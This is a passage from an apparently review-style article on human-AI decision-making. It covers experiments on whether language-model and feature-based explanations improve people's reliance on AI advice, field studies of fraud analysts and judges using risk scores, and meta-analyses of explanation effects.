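Li and colleagues then built a program that learned from earlier participants how people react to different reasons, and used it to choose which reasons to show in each case. People who saw this selection were significantly more accurate than people who saw reasons presented in other ways. They also followed wrong advice less often and saw fewer reasons. The same language model wrote the sentences in both experiments, so the improvement came from how the reasons were selected, not how fluently they were written.

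Two other studies suggest that wording and format can change reliance without making it more appropriate. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), 306 people judged loan applications with AI advice, and those who could explore the explanations through a chat tended to rely more on the AI. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?*, Okoso, Yang and Baba (2025) gave people a reoffending risk score with reasons written in a neutral tone or another tone, such as a formal one. The effect of tone on people's predictions depended on attributes such as age and personality. A designer who replaces a bar chart with prose therefore introduces tone, which can influence decisions even though it has nothing to do with the evidence.

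### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

Written reasons might have more effect on tasks where people can work out the answer from the information they are given. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested university students in science and engineering on two such tasks.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They answered alone, answered again after seeing the AI's choice, and answered a third time after seeing an explanation. In one half of the experiment the explanation was a short text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in the other half it was a heatmap from a different model. These are the combined results:

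| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate but did not raise their confidence. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy, even when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people were right 34% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

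A second puzzle experiment put 100 students into five groups of 20. For each group with AI advice, the researchers chose ten puzzles, six of which the AI had answered correctly. Students without AI advice were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with it were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time and did not differ significantly from one another. Students who read written reasons corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected the most, 37.5%, but differences this large could be due to chance (p = .055).

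The third experiment used ten logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, and the researchers again chose the questions so that six of its answers were correct. There were four groups of 20 students.

| What students saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
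| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With four options per question, the accuracy formula still works if its second term uses the share of the AI's errors that people corrected:

answer only: 0.6 × 62.5 + 0.4 × 27.5 = 37.5 + 11.0 = 48.5%

answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation: 0.6 × 89.2 + 0.4 × 47.5 = 53.5 + 19.0 = 72.5%

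Of the 24-point gain, 16 points came from following right advice more often and eight from correcting errors. People in this group got better at telling right advice from wrong, whereas shading in the hotel review study raised agreement with both equally. They were also the only group to beat the AI's own score of 60%.

This is the best result for explanations of any experiment described so far, but the study was small. Each group made 80 decisions on questions the AI got wrong. Students corrected 38 of these errors with ChatGPT-5's explanations and 22 with the answer alone. If the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 5 to 35 percentage points. But each group's 80 decisions covered the same four questions, so one or two unusually revealing explanations could account for much of the effect. Even in the best group, students answered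 wrongly in 42 of the 80 decisions.

### Why the reasons helped on one task only

The verification account predicts a benefit on the logic questions because a reader can check each reason against the passage. A visual puzzle also contains everything needed to check the answer, but the reader has to turn a sentence about shapes back into shapes, and that effort may explain the difference. Cohen and colleagues suggest something similar, and cognitive fit theory would predict the same result.

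The explanations also differed in what they contained. For the puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to choose the best option and explain why. For the logic questions, they asked ChatGPT-5 to comment on every option, so a student could compare the comments and might notice that a rejected option had a more convincing one than the AI's choice. Similarly, in the clinical studies, one of the few explanations that helped doctors reject wrong advice presented the case for and against a diagnosis.

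The quality of the reasons probably differed as well. Claude had trouble counting the shapes in some puzzles, so the researchers had to tell it the numbers. The experiments differed in task, model and instructions, so they can't show which difference mattered. An easy follow-up would give half the students only ChatGPT-5's comment on the option it chose. If they corrected as many errors as the others, the comparison between options would not be the cause.

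### Used cars and advice that sounds confirmed

A larger experiment found a much smaller benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1's advice was right for 75% of the cars, according to three independent experts. Half of the participants also saw written reasons for the advice.

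With reasons, people followed right advice 74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% without reasons, which is no detectable change. The effect on accuracy was:

0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3 = about 3 points

When people saw the reasons, their agreement with right advice rose by 4.7 points and their agreement with wrong advice by 2.3 points, but the two increases did not differ significantly. This does not establish that the reasons made people follow the AI more only when it was right. People may simply have agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. Even the group that saw the most information was right only 66.9% of the time and would have done better by accepting all the advice.

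To test another kind of transparency in this experiment, the researchers had GPT-5.1 judge each car from its photographs, from its written specifications, and from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate whether the AI was right.

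People still took agreement between the separate verdicts as evidence that the advice was right. When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the rate at which people followed right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rate at which they overrode wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. People do not always ignore conflict, since Tsuchiya and Baba's participants reacted strongly when one of three AIs disagreed with the other two. But they may not know how to interpret conflict within a single system. All three verdicts also came from the same model, which could make the same mistake each time.

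The gap between 3 points and 24 could have several causes. A reader can confirm from a car listing that the mileage is high, but not that the price is fair. Each reason also supported a single verdict without addressing the alternative. Finally, the law-school study was so small that it may have greatly overstated its effect.

### Longer explanations and surer readers

If readers judged written explanations by their quality, good ones would raise confidence in right answers and poor ones would lower confidence in wrong answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 301 people in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read a question, a language model's answer and its explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The questions were either multiple choice, on academic and professional subjects, or short trivia.

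The researchers measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is given a higher estimated chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. People who read the models' usual explanations scored between 59% and 60%. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored between 75% and 78%. It therefore contained useful information about likely errors that was missing from the explanations.

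Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. Some answers came with only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", others with a short reason, and others with a long one (about 115 words for one model). Longer explanations made people more confident but did not help them spot errors. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reason.

*Quality Without Usefulness* tested whether the content of the extra text matters. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) turned SHAP results into prose and found that it raised confidence but not accuracy, and that text without useful content also raised confidence. However, the two language models that wrote the prose also served as its readers, so the result is only a reason to run the same test on people.

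Expressions of doubt did help people judge whether the model was right. Steyvers and colleagues selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when confidence was low. With these responses, people estimated the model's chance of being right more accurately and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they had no better answers to give. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. The confidence scores that Zhang and colleagues tested had also improved calibration but not accuracy.

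This study tested GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The finding about length may well hold for newer models, since it concerns readers more than models, but those models may express doubt differently.

### Reasons with the evidence attached

People distinguished right advice from wrong much better in an experiment that let them check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims, half of which the AI got wrong. For each claim, they chose between using the verdict and doing more research. They could click to open the two documents the verdict was based on.

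| What participants saw with the verdict | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty score only | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Written reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Written reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The gap between the two rates was 37 to 39 points in every group, and the written reasons made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues credit the documents, which participants cited most often as a basis for their decisions. Every group had documents, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Participants could also easily avoid a commitment by choosing more research, which most decisions don't allow.

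Participants read less when they were given written reasons. Without them, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups that had them. Reading less did no visible harm here, but a reader who accepts a summary in place of the source depends on the summary being accurate. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers, and that people treated inconsistencies within an explanation as a warning. Readers can check both sources and consistency without knowing how the model works.

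### What stated trust adds

Warren and colleagues also measured stated trust, and found that people who trusted the system more used its verdicts more often (r = .425). Differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the AI, so a trust score is a poor predictor of what a particular person will do. Because half of the verdicts were wrong, following more of them was not a sign of better judgement.

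It is also unclear whether trust led people to follow the AI or the reverse, because they rated their trust after the last claim. Those who had used many of the AI's verdicts may have decided that they must trust it. The paper also reports a negative correlation between trust and following the AI within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups did not differ significantly in either measure, so these correlations could not combine into a clearly positive one, and one set of signs is probably a mistake. The positive sign fits participants' comments better, since some wrote that they checked the evidence because they did not trust the AI.

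Stated trust can also depend on the subject of a text. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people rated short advisory paragraphs on a five-point scale. Average trust was 4.15 for medical text and 3.85 for financial text, a significant difference. Each subject had its own paragraphs, so the medical ones may have scored higher because they were better written. The survey did not test whether anyone acted on the advice or could tell whether it was right.

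Todkar mainly wanted to know whether disclaimers such as "This is general information, not medical advice" make readers more careful. The position and prominence of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for the version rated most influential, which suggests that such ratings are a poor measure of what actually swayed them. If the difference in trust between subject areas is real, though, a bank could not use a trust score from a medical study to predict trust in its own system, even with the same model and style of writing.

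### What more accurate models change

Most of the advice in these experiments was right 60% to 76% of the time, partly because researchers chose cases to include enough errors. As models improve, people's accuracy rises more if they agree with all advice more often, and less if they catch more errors. The table compares two hypothetical effects of an explanation on a two-option task. In the first, people agree with all advice 10 percentage points more often. In the second, they correct 20 percentage points more of the AI's errors, as the students did with ChatGPT-5's explanations.

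| AI accuracy | Gain from agreeing more | Gain from correcting more errors |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2 points | +8 points |
| 75% | +5 points | +5 points |
| 95% | +9 points | +1 point |

According to Mishra and colleagues, persuasion helps only when the AI is more reliable than the person. This becomes true of more people and more tasks as models improve, so merely persuasive explanations will look increasingly effective in studies that report only accuracy.

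Careful checking can lower accuracy when the AI is usually right. The students with ChatGPT-5's explanations rejected about 11% of its right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones. The AI was right 60% of the time, and the students were 12.5 percentage points more accurate. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, then out of 1,000 questions they would correct about 24 errors but reject about 103 right answers. Their accuracy would be 87%, eight points below the AI's. At these rates, checking lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 81% of the time. People who knew how good the AI was would probably overrule it less, but then they would also catch fewer errors.

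As models improve, their remaining errors may be harder to spot, because a better model probably eliminates the obvious ones first. This is still a conjecture, since none of these studies compared a weaker and a stronger model on the same task, but some results suggest it. In the law-school experiment, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so readers had little warning of the errors.

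*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) measured how much people could improve on GPT-5-mini's answers to questions covering specialist knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and the detection of deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions, and people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The model was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9%, so even someone who always knew which of the two to believe could reach only about 78%. A rule that chose between them based on confidence reached only 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. The researchers left one set of factual questions out of this comparison because the model got 98.3% of them right.

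Xu and colleagues also tested written explanations on the questions where the model was least confident. Participants saw its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points when the model's preferred answer was right and 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not significant. Seeing a second answer was therefore not enough to reproduce the error correction in the law-school experiment, although these questions were much harder for participants.

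Readers may also find it hard to learn from experience which arguments to distrust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss science and logic questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In earlier conversations, the chatbot had always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful chatbot later persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

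People in this experiment learned whom to trust from the outcomes rather than the arguments. Learning from outcomes is slow when the model is accurate. If an AI is right 95% of the time, someone who learns whether 20 of its answers were right has a 36% chance of seeing no mistakes.

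## Professionals at work in courts and fraud review

Professionals differ from the participants in most experiments in more than their training. They may know things about a case that the model does not use, they work under time pressure, and they have to answer for their mistakes. They may also wait months to learn how a case turned out, or never learn. The vignette studies used trained doctors but reproduced few of these other conditions. Few studies have observed people doing their own jobs, and of those described here, only two, both of fraud analysts, tested explanations.

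### Three fraud analysts

An online retailer uses a model to score each payment for fraud risk. The system automatically approves low-risk payments and declines high-risk ones, and human analysts decide most of the uncertain cases. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations helped three of these analysts.

The analysts reviewed real past transactions in three stages. In the first, they saw only the transaction details. The second added the model's score, and the third added an explanation. Each explanation listed the six features that had influenced the score most, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it. The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

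| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

With the score, analysts decided faster, but their accuracy fell by 11 points, to about that of a coin toss. That drop was significant at the 10% threshold the researchers had set (p = .08). Adding explanations recovered 5 to 9 points, but no explanation did significantly better than the score alone.

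### The same analysts in conditions closer to the job

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, argued that this experiment was still too far from the analysts' real work. They repeated it with the same retailer and the same three analysts, using transactions the analysts had not seen before, and made these changes:

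| Part of the design | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of transactions that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate |
| Main measure of good decisions | Accuracy and error rates | Revenue lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate to a senior analyst |
| Fake explanations for comparison | None | Random features and irrelevant features |
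| Transactions per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions about confidence and information | None without explanations | The same in every condition |
| Interviews afterwards | None | With all three analysts |

The share of fraud can change which condition looks best, even if nobody's behaviour changes. If f is the share of transactions that are fraudulent, then:

accuracy = f × share of frauds caught + (1 − f) × share of legitimate payments approved

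Applying the analysts' rates from the earlier experiment to a sample with 15% fraud gives a different ranking:

| What analysts saw | Accuracy as reported | Accuracy at 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 77.0% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 72.1% |
| With an explanation (average of three) | 58.3% | 79.3% |

Analysts would probably decide differently if fraud were rarer, so the last column is not a forecast. But it shows that analysts' better performance without the model's help depended on an artificial mix of cases.

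Accuracy is also a poor measure at the real fraud rate, because approving every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of the revenue that perfect decisions would have earned.

They estimated that approving a fraudulent order costs the retailer three times the order's value, because it loses the goods, refunds the cardholder and may attract more fraud. Declining a legitimate order has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer, whose future purchases are worth three times the order, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. On a $100 order, approving fraud costs $300 and declining a legitimate order costs an average of $80. An analyst who could not escalate should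 therefore decline any order with more than about a 21% chance of fraud (80/380), although an accuracy score would penalise most of those decisions.

### What the score and the explanations changed

| What analysts saw | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
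| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

The score raised accuracy by almost six points but did not appreciably reduce dollar regret, because analysts caught about the same share of frauds with it as without it. Adding explanations to the score did not significantly change regret, accuracy or escalation. SHAP and TreeInterpreter explanations significantly slowed analysts, by 16 and 14 seconds respectively.

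The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment, which accounts for about 35 of the 79 seconds without the score and 13 of the 51 seconds with it. The score therefore saved only about six seconds of the analysts' own time per decision, and the rest of the saving came from fewer escalations. Without the penalty, every explanation, including the fake ones, added about 4 to 15 seconds, apparently because analysts spent time reading whatever they were given.

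The analysts were also certain about more of their decisions, up from 12% with the details alone to 24% with the score, and more than ten percentage points higher still with real explanations. With fake explanations, they were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information much lower. They could evidently tell real explanations from fake ones, but dollar regret and accuracy were similar with both, so a company that asked its analysts whether explanations helped would have got a misleading answer.

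Jesus and colleagues reported no significant gain in accuracy from explanations over the score alone, so the two studies largely agree on explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues nevertheless describe the earlier study as having found a significant gain, and call their own conclusion drastically different. The studies differ more clearly on the score, which lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other, although the same analysts took part in both. Several parts of the design changed at once, so nobody can say which change caused the reversal.

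The later study does not prove that explanations are useless to these analysts. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the margin of error for comparing the share caught in two conditions is about 16 percentage points. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with SHAP as the first explanation and the fake ones last, so practice may have affected the comparison. The analysts got no feedback during the experiment, whereas they learn from feedback in their real job. In the interviews, they asked to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions, which is closer to an example-based explanation than to the lists they were given.

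### Judges and bail in Wisconsin

The court studies below tested risk scores and recommendations, not explanations. They can show whether judges respond to a score the way lay participants do, but not whether explanations help judges.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing there, a judge either releases an arrested person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. It uses age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. A fixed formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

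The trial randomly determined in which cases the judge saw the scores and recommendation. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests. The table uses counts from Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint to show how often the judge set cash bail:

| Tool's recommendation | Judge had not seen it | Judge had seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
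| All cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The recommendation shifted cash bail towards people the tool rated as riskier, without making the judge harsher overall. It raised agreement with the tool from 69.9% to 75.5%, removing about 19% of the disagreements. In the lay experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants switched to the AI's answer in 23% of disagreements. The similarity between the two figures could be a coincidence, but it gives no sign that judges are much more or less willing than lay people to follow a bare score.

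### People whose outcomes nobody sees

To find out whether these changes improved decisions, researchers need to know what each person would have done if released on a signature bond. They can observe this only for people who received one, so they can't tell whether cash bail was unnecessary when a judge set it. This selective labels problem affects any study of real decisions in which the decision determines what can be observed. The fraud experiments avoided it by replaying old transactions that already had fraud labels.

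Randomisation solves part of the problem. Imagine two random groups of 1,000 arrested people. The number who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups. Suppose that without the tool the judge gives signature bonds to 560 such people, and with it to 580. Then the tool must have spared about 20 people an unnecessary cash bail, even though nobody can say how many still received one, or who they were. In general:

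change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in correct signature bonds)

This works only if the tool affects people's behaviour solely through the judge's decision. A judge who told people their scores might break that condition.

Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again, or gave a signature bond to someone who was. However, the trial had little chance of detecting a change. If the recommendation only ever moved the judge towards agreeing with the tool, it changed about 5.6% of decisions. Had the tool been right in 65% of those, as often as the COMPAS score was in Florida, the share of wrong decisions would have fallen by 1.7 percentage points (5.6 × (0.65 − 0.35)). A simple comparison of two groups this size has a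 margin of error of about seven points.

The trial never let the tool decide alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range of possible results for comparing the tool alone with the judge. They found that the tool alone would set more unnecessary cash bail than the judge. For new crimes of any kind, the judge was clearly preferable only if an unnecessary cash bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data do not show which is better. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, would also have set more unnecessary cash bail than the judge.

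The method also treats cash bail as the right decision for anyone who would be arrested again if released on a signature bond. Some of those people would be arrested again whatever the judge decided, so cash bail would not prevent their new arrests. Telling them apart from people whose new arrests cash bail would prevent requires stronger assumptions.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia adopted risk scores for sentencing. In 2002, the state began scoring people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences who faced jail or prison. If the score fell below a cutoff, the state recommended an alternative such as probation, but judges could ignore it. The figures here come from Stevenson and Doleac's 2019 working paper.

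People just above and just below the cutoff should be almost identical apart from the recommendation. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So the recommendation influenced sentences, but fewer than half of the people who received it avoided jail or prison as recommended.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the scores were introduced. Overall incarceration of eligible defendants did not change, and they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, similarly concludes that such tools have changed bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

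The result in Virginia was disappointing partly because judges had goals besides predicting crime. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After judges began receiving the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

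An experiment that grades people on the accuracy of their predictions would count this leniency as underreliance. Lay participants may therefore be reasonable stand-ins for judges in estimating how far a score moves people on average, but much worse ones in predicting when judges will override it. The leniency also complicates the case for explanations, because a judge who reads that a defendant's youth raised the score might reasonably give the score less weight, even though the prediction is sound.

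Virginia's judges already had something like a feature-based explanation. The score was a sum of points for facts such as age and prior convictions, and judges received the worksheets used to calculate it. But the front page showed only whether the state recommended an alternative punishment, and the study did not test whether they read further.

Being accountable for decisions had effects that a small cash bonus is unlikely to reproduce. Virginia also introduced a score for sex offences that could only lengthen the recommended sentence, yet sentences fell on average. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges from blame if the person reoffended. Several judges told them that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who would not have. This explanation is a guess, but if it is right, judges may use advice partly to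 defend decisions they already favoured.

Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for black defendants. In the courts that seemed to respond most to the scores, disparities grew, partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to black defendants with the same scores. Similarly, high scores influenced Green and Chen's lay participants more when the defendant was black.

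### Experience and repeated use

Judges in Virginia seemed to use the scores less over time, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that they did not find the scores useful. Most experiments last less than an hour, so they would not show such a change.

Job experience may also affect how closely people follow advice. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that among staff who screen calls to a child abuse hotline, less experienced workers followed the risk scores more closely. This fits the clinical finding that experts are less likely to follow wrong advice, but it does not show which group made better decisions. Experienced workers may have had information that the model did not use, or they may have been overconfident.

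Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, set out how to measure such changes. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they use a system repeatedly. They define four effects, illustrated here with invented figures for a worker who would be right in 65% of cases without ever having had AI advice:

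| Effect | Comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Advice for the first time, against never having it | 70% − 65% = +5 points |
| Habituation | Advice all along, against advice for the first time | 66% − 70% = −4 points |
| Global | Advice all along, against never having it | 66% − 65% = +1 point |
| Skilling | Losing advice after long use, against never having it | 60% − 65% = −5 points |

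The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. In this example, a short experiment would show a gain of five points, but an employer would eventually gain one point. The worker would also have become worse at doing the job without the system.

The Dane County trial could not separate these effects, because it randomised cases. Seeing scores in some cases may change how a judge decides the others, just as Green and Chen's participants made better first estimates after seeing the model's scores for earlier defendants. Comparing cases with and without scores would then understate or overstate the tool's effect. A test for this spillover in the trial found none, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect any.

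They propose randomising people instead, so that some have the system throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing people who have just started with those who have had it all along gives the habituation effect, and comparing people who have just stopped with those who never had it gives the skilling effect. The design needs many people doing the same job, which is often impossible. The fraud studies used all three analysts available for the work.

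## Pooled results and attempts to predict behaviour on new tasks

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit from explanations, so their non-significant results do not show that the benefit is zero. A meta-analysis combines many studies and can detect effects that each would miss alone. It can also measure how much the effect varies between studies, which matters more for predicting what will happen on a new task.

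### Putting different studies on one scale

To combine studies that scored people differently, researchers convert each result to a standardised effect size:

effect size = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation of individual scores

In the income and reoffending experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so an effect size of 0.1 is a gain of 0.9 points, or about one more correct answer in 110 decisions.

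Results differ between studies partly by chance and partly because the true effects differ, which statisticians call heterogeneity. To measure it, they take each result's distance from the pooled average in units of its standard error, square it, and add up the squares to get Q. If chance were the only cause, Q would be about k − 1, where k is the number of results. The share of variation beyond chance is:

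I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

### Explained advice against unexplained advice

Haag's meta-analysis covers 33 studies from 27 articles, with tasks ranging from predicting income and reoffending to identifying wild bees and flagging toxic comments. Haag included only studies that scored decisions as right or wrong and gave different kinds of help to different people. This excluded studies in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, a common design in experiments with clinicians.

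| Comparison | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained against unexplained advice | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| – feature-based explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| – example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
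| – counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The first row gives the combined effect of the advice and the explanation (I² = 86%), and the second gives the effect of the explanation alone (I² = 50%). With a standard deviation of 9 points, giving unaided people advice with an explanation would raise their accuracy by almost five points, but adding an explanation for people who already had the advice would raise theirs by less than one point.

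An experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09. Liu, Lai and Tan had one of the larger samples described so far, with 1,296 people per task split into six groups. We therefore expect most single experiments to find no significant gain from explanations, even if the small average gain is real.

The reported benefit of explanations may not be real. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, marking studies down if, for example, they described their randomisation poorly or excluded participants after assigning them to groups. The benefit was largest in the four studies at high risk and was not significant in the 17 at low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The low-risk studies are compatible with an effect of 0.09, so explanations may help slightly or not at all.

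The form of explanation did not account for the differences between studies (p = .49). Of the three forms, only feature-based explanations had a significant effect, but the intervals for the other two include the same benefit. The counterfactual category also contains the rules that Alufaisan and colleagues tested, which give people nearly the opposite information from counterfactuals, so the category's average is a poor guide to the effect of either.

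Haag could not test whether the AI's accuracy mattered, because too few studies reported it or it varied too little. This is a serious gap because the same change in how often people agree with the AI can raise accuracy in one study and not in another. The pooled effect therefore depends partly on how accurate an AI each research team chose.

### Why a stable average does not predict the next result

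The average of 0.09 is stable in one sense. When Haag left out each study in turn, it stayed between 0.08 and 0.10. Haag then removed the five estimates furthest from what the model predicted. The average barely changed, at 0.10, but most of the heterogeneity disappeared:

all 68 comparisons: (133.5 − 67) / 133.5 = 50%

without the five: (73.3 − 62) / 73.3 = 15%

Haag concludes that a few unusual conditions caused most of the variation, probably because of differences in context. But removing the most extreme results from any set makes the rest look more alike, and about three of 68 results would cross Haag's cutoff by chance. If the five extreme results came from tasks where explanations really helped a lot or did harm, they are the results someone with a new task most needs to know about.

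An average effect can be stable and still be useless for predicting the effect on a particular task. Suppose explanations raise accuracy by 5 points on half of all tasks and lower it by 3 points on the other half. A large meta-analysis would reliably find an average gain of about one point, and leaving out any single study would hardly change that estimate. But a company that expected a one-point gain on its own task would be wrong, because every task either gains 5 points or loses 3.

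A prediction interval addresses this problem by estimating the range that should contain the true effect in 95% of new studies. A confidence interval shows only how precisely researchers know the average effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) reports both. It pooled 11 comparisons of explained and unexplained advice, with 999 observations, and found an average effect of 0.07 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from −0.15 to 0.30, and the prediction interval from −0.59 to 0.74. With a standard deviation of 9 points, the prediction interval runs from a loss of about five points to a gain of almost seven.

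Haag's larger sample gives a more precise average, but the tasks still vary just as much. If all 68 comparisons were equally precise, Haag's figures would imply a prediction interval from roughly −0.35 to 0.53. Without the five outlying estimates, the interval would run from roughly −0.1 to 0.3. Even this narrower interval includes small losses as well as gains that many organisations would pay for.

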